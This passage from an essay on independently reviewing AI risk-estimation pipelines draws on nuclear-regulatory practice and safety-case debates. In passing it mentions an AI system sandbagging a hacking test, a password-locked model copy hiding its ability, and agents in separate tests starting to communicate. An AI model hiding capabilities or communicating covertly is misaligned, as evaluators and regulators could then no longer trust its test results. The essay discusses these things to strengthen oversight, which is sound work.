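| Compare with outcomes | Harm exceeded its limit and nobody has explained why |
| Check the allowance for unknowns | The claim covers all harm, but the allowance is zero |

After any of these findings, the reviewer should return the file, because the later steps would examine an estimate that is about to change.

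A pipeline can cover every step and still be right by accident. The NRC accepts an evaluation model only if the company shows that the model gets "the right answer for the right reasons", with no sign that someone adjusted the settings until one result matched. Suppose an AI pipeline predicts 500 attempts with a 0.06 probability of success, and the real figures are 1,000 and 0.03. The pipeline fails this test, since its prediction of 30 successes is correct only because the two errors cancel.

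The NRC's reviewers finish by writing a report in which they accept or reject the model and set out any restrictions. They must also list what nobody reviewed, and why. The agency has found that it can enforce a restriction only if the company writes it into the approved description of the model. So if an AI reviewer certifies a pipeline only for systems that the developer hosts, that limit should appear in the pipeline's own documents as well as in the reviewer's report.

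### Why the reviewer should try to prove the estimate too low

The developer's file resembles a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The most prominent critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who examined their role in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether it is or not, and that people trying to prove safety will concentrate on evidence that supports it. This is confirmation bias, and she believes reviewers suffer from it too, as she wrote in *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

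The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the usual example. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry after a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan, called the safety case "riddled with errors" and said it "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists but think regulators can deal with it. Peter Wilkinson, a former regulator of North Sea oil and gas, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators emphasize rigorous challenge so strongly. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. A contributor to another mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias among the assessors they knew, and pointed out that some companies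 present the same evidence for the same equipment whether or not the regulator asks for a safety case.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases. They also describe the evidence that safety cases are worthwhile as poor, though they note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

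Wilkinson is right that a file needs a determined challenger, but one who expects the file to be sound may not challenge it enough. Leveson's alternative, prescriptive rules based on past experience, isn't available for most AI risks because there is so little experience to draw on. A better remedy is to give the reviewer the goal of showing that the pipeline can underestimate the risk, which is the opposite of the developer's goal.

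*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence against the bias. In its method, a reviewer writes down each doubt about the argument as a "defeater". According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the developer must then refute the defeater or accept it as a remaining risk, and it stays on file so that later reviewers can see the developer's answer. They also ask whether a piece of evidence would support the opposite claim. For example, a weak system would be expected to score low on a hacking test, but so would a strong one that is sandbagging.

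Bloomfield and Rushby also see a role for a "counter-case", which here would be a full argument that the groups' yearly loss exceeds $72M. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are wary of a related idea, the "risk case", which the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected. But risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas a counter-case would supplement the safety case.

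The reviewer should also run tests. If 10 of the developer's 100 reported results are wrong, repeating 20 chosen at random has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the errors. A random sample could still miss a single important error, so the reviewer should repeat all the results for the parts that most influence the risk estimate.

A harder test uses an AI system with a hidden ability. The reviewer prepares two copies of a system that would raise the groups' probability of success to 0.06 and the expected yearly loss they cause to $30M. One copy has a password lock that makes it look much weaker. The pipeline passes only if it estimates a yearly loss of at least $30M for both copies, since criminals could cause the same harm with the locked copy after unlocking it. The test checks the testers' elicitation, the margin and the final calculation together.

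Regulators could test their reviewers by planting ten errors that understate the risk in a practice file and counting how many each reviewer finds. In the discussion with Leveson, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes them worse at finding errors.

### Who should review, and how many people it takes

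A reviewer isn't independent if the developer can hire someone else after a bad report. A regulator could assign the reviewers and pay them from a fee on all developers. The people who built the pipeline or supplied its estimates should answer the reviewer's questions but have no part in the verdict. NRC reviewers look for some of this separation even within a company, by checking that its peer reviews included experts from outside the development team.

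Touzet and colleagues suggest having developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They present this as only one option and consider it an open question who should do the modelling and who should do the auditing.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder than agreeing on their role. Leveson wrote in 2014 that Norway had about 100 specialists to oversee 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She expected that, with so few inspectors, a system of safety cases would leave the US without adequate oversight. She also described a European industry whose systems had become too complex for its regulators to understand, so they accepted the companies' probabilistic analyses. A regulator there had no answer when she asked how they could tell whether the results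 were even reasonable.

Reviewers of AI systems face a more extreme version of this problem, because the developers don't fully understand their systems either. Reviewers therefore need to run tests as well as follow the argument. Testing requires access to the AI system without safeguards, computing time, and staff who know how criminals work. If reviewers don't have enough of these to test every pipeline, it would be better to certify a few properly than to approve many from their documentation alone.

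### What reactor operators report after approval

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, reactor operators must estimate how each change to an approved evaluation model, and each error they find in it, affects the calculated temperature. They must report any effects to the NRC at least once a year, or within 30 days once the effects add up to more than 50 °F, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. The 30-day report must include a proposed schedule for a new analysis or other remedy.

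If a correction takes the calculated result over a safety limit, the operator must propose immediate steps to show that the plant complies or to make it comply. The NRC can restrict a reactor's operation if the operator's calculations don't meet the rule. A company with an approved standard design must send its reports to the NRC and to everyone who relies on that design.

When a company changes an approved model, the NRC's reviewers can limit their review to the new material if nothing in it undermines the earlier approval. For a small correction, they may ask the company to repeat the tests of the affected part and a few others to check that nothing else has changed. The company may also need fewer tests if the model is very conservative, but it has to quantify that conservatism for the whole model. AI developers can't yet do this, so they have little basis for asking to run fewer tests.

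### When an AI certificate should lapse

An AI rule could set the threshold at 10% of the certified estimate, or $7.2M for the criminal groups. If a developer makes three corrections of $3M each, each is below the threshold, but their $9M total is above it. The deadline should probably be shorter than 30 days, perhaps a week, because AI systems and attackers' methods change much faster than reactors. Both the percentage and the deadline would be matters of judgement.

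Some events should trigger action even before anyone has calculated their effect:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated AI system | The developer gives the system web access | Don't apply the certificate until the tests have been rerun |
| Better elicitation method | A new tool raises an older system's score from 30% to 42% | Retest, and use a larger margin in the meantime |
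| Saturated test | The system solves 39 of 40 tasks | Assume the dangerous ability until there is a harder test |
| Outcome above the estimate | The groups succeed 80 times in a year when the limit was 62 | Raise the estimate at once and look for the cause |
| Changed grader | The vendor updates the underlying AI model | Repeat the reference tests |
| New kind of failure | Agents in separate tests start to communicate | Add a scenario and review the allowance for unknowns |

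The developer should also warn companies that have built products on its AI system, since they may be relying on the same risk estimate.

Regulators need to be able to suspend or withdraw a pipeline's approval. Suspension would stop a developer from using the pipeline to justify new releases until a reviewer had checked the developer's fix to it. Withdrawal would end the approval altogether, and would suit a pipeline that had underestimated several unrelated risks or a developer that had hidden a failed test. In either case, the regulator has to decide what happens to systems already in use. It could require tighter safeguards or restrict access until the developer has a sound estimate. If a system's weights are public, the regulator can only stop further releases.

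Without such rules, a certificate can turn into what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the developer's argument. They criticise work on AI safety cases for focusing on the decision to release a system. In other safety-critical industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired.

### What current rules ask for

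The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to asking for conservative risk estimates. It covers risk modelling, elicitation and the quality of evaluations, and it requires developers to leave a safety margin for problems such as too little elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But developers can express the risk itself in qualitative terms, and they don't have to show how likely their estimate is to be below the true risk. A developer could therefore follow the code with a best estimate and a margin that hasn't been shown to be large enough.

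President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures requires a conservative risk estimate. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without checking whether those procedures underestimate risk. For the audit to cover this, the auditor's instructions would have to include the formal claim, a required level of confidence and the power to repeat the company's tests.
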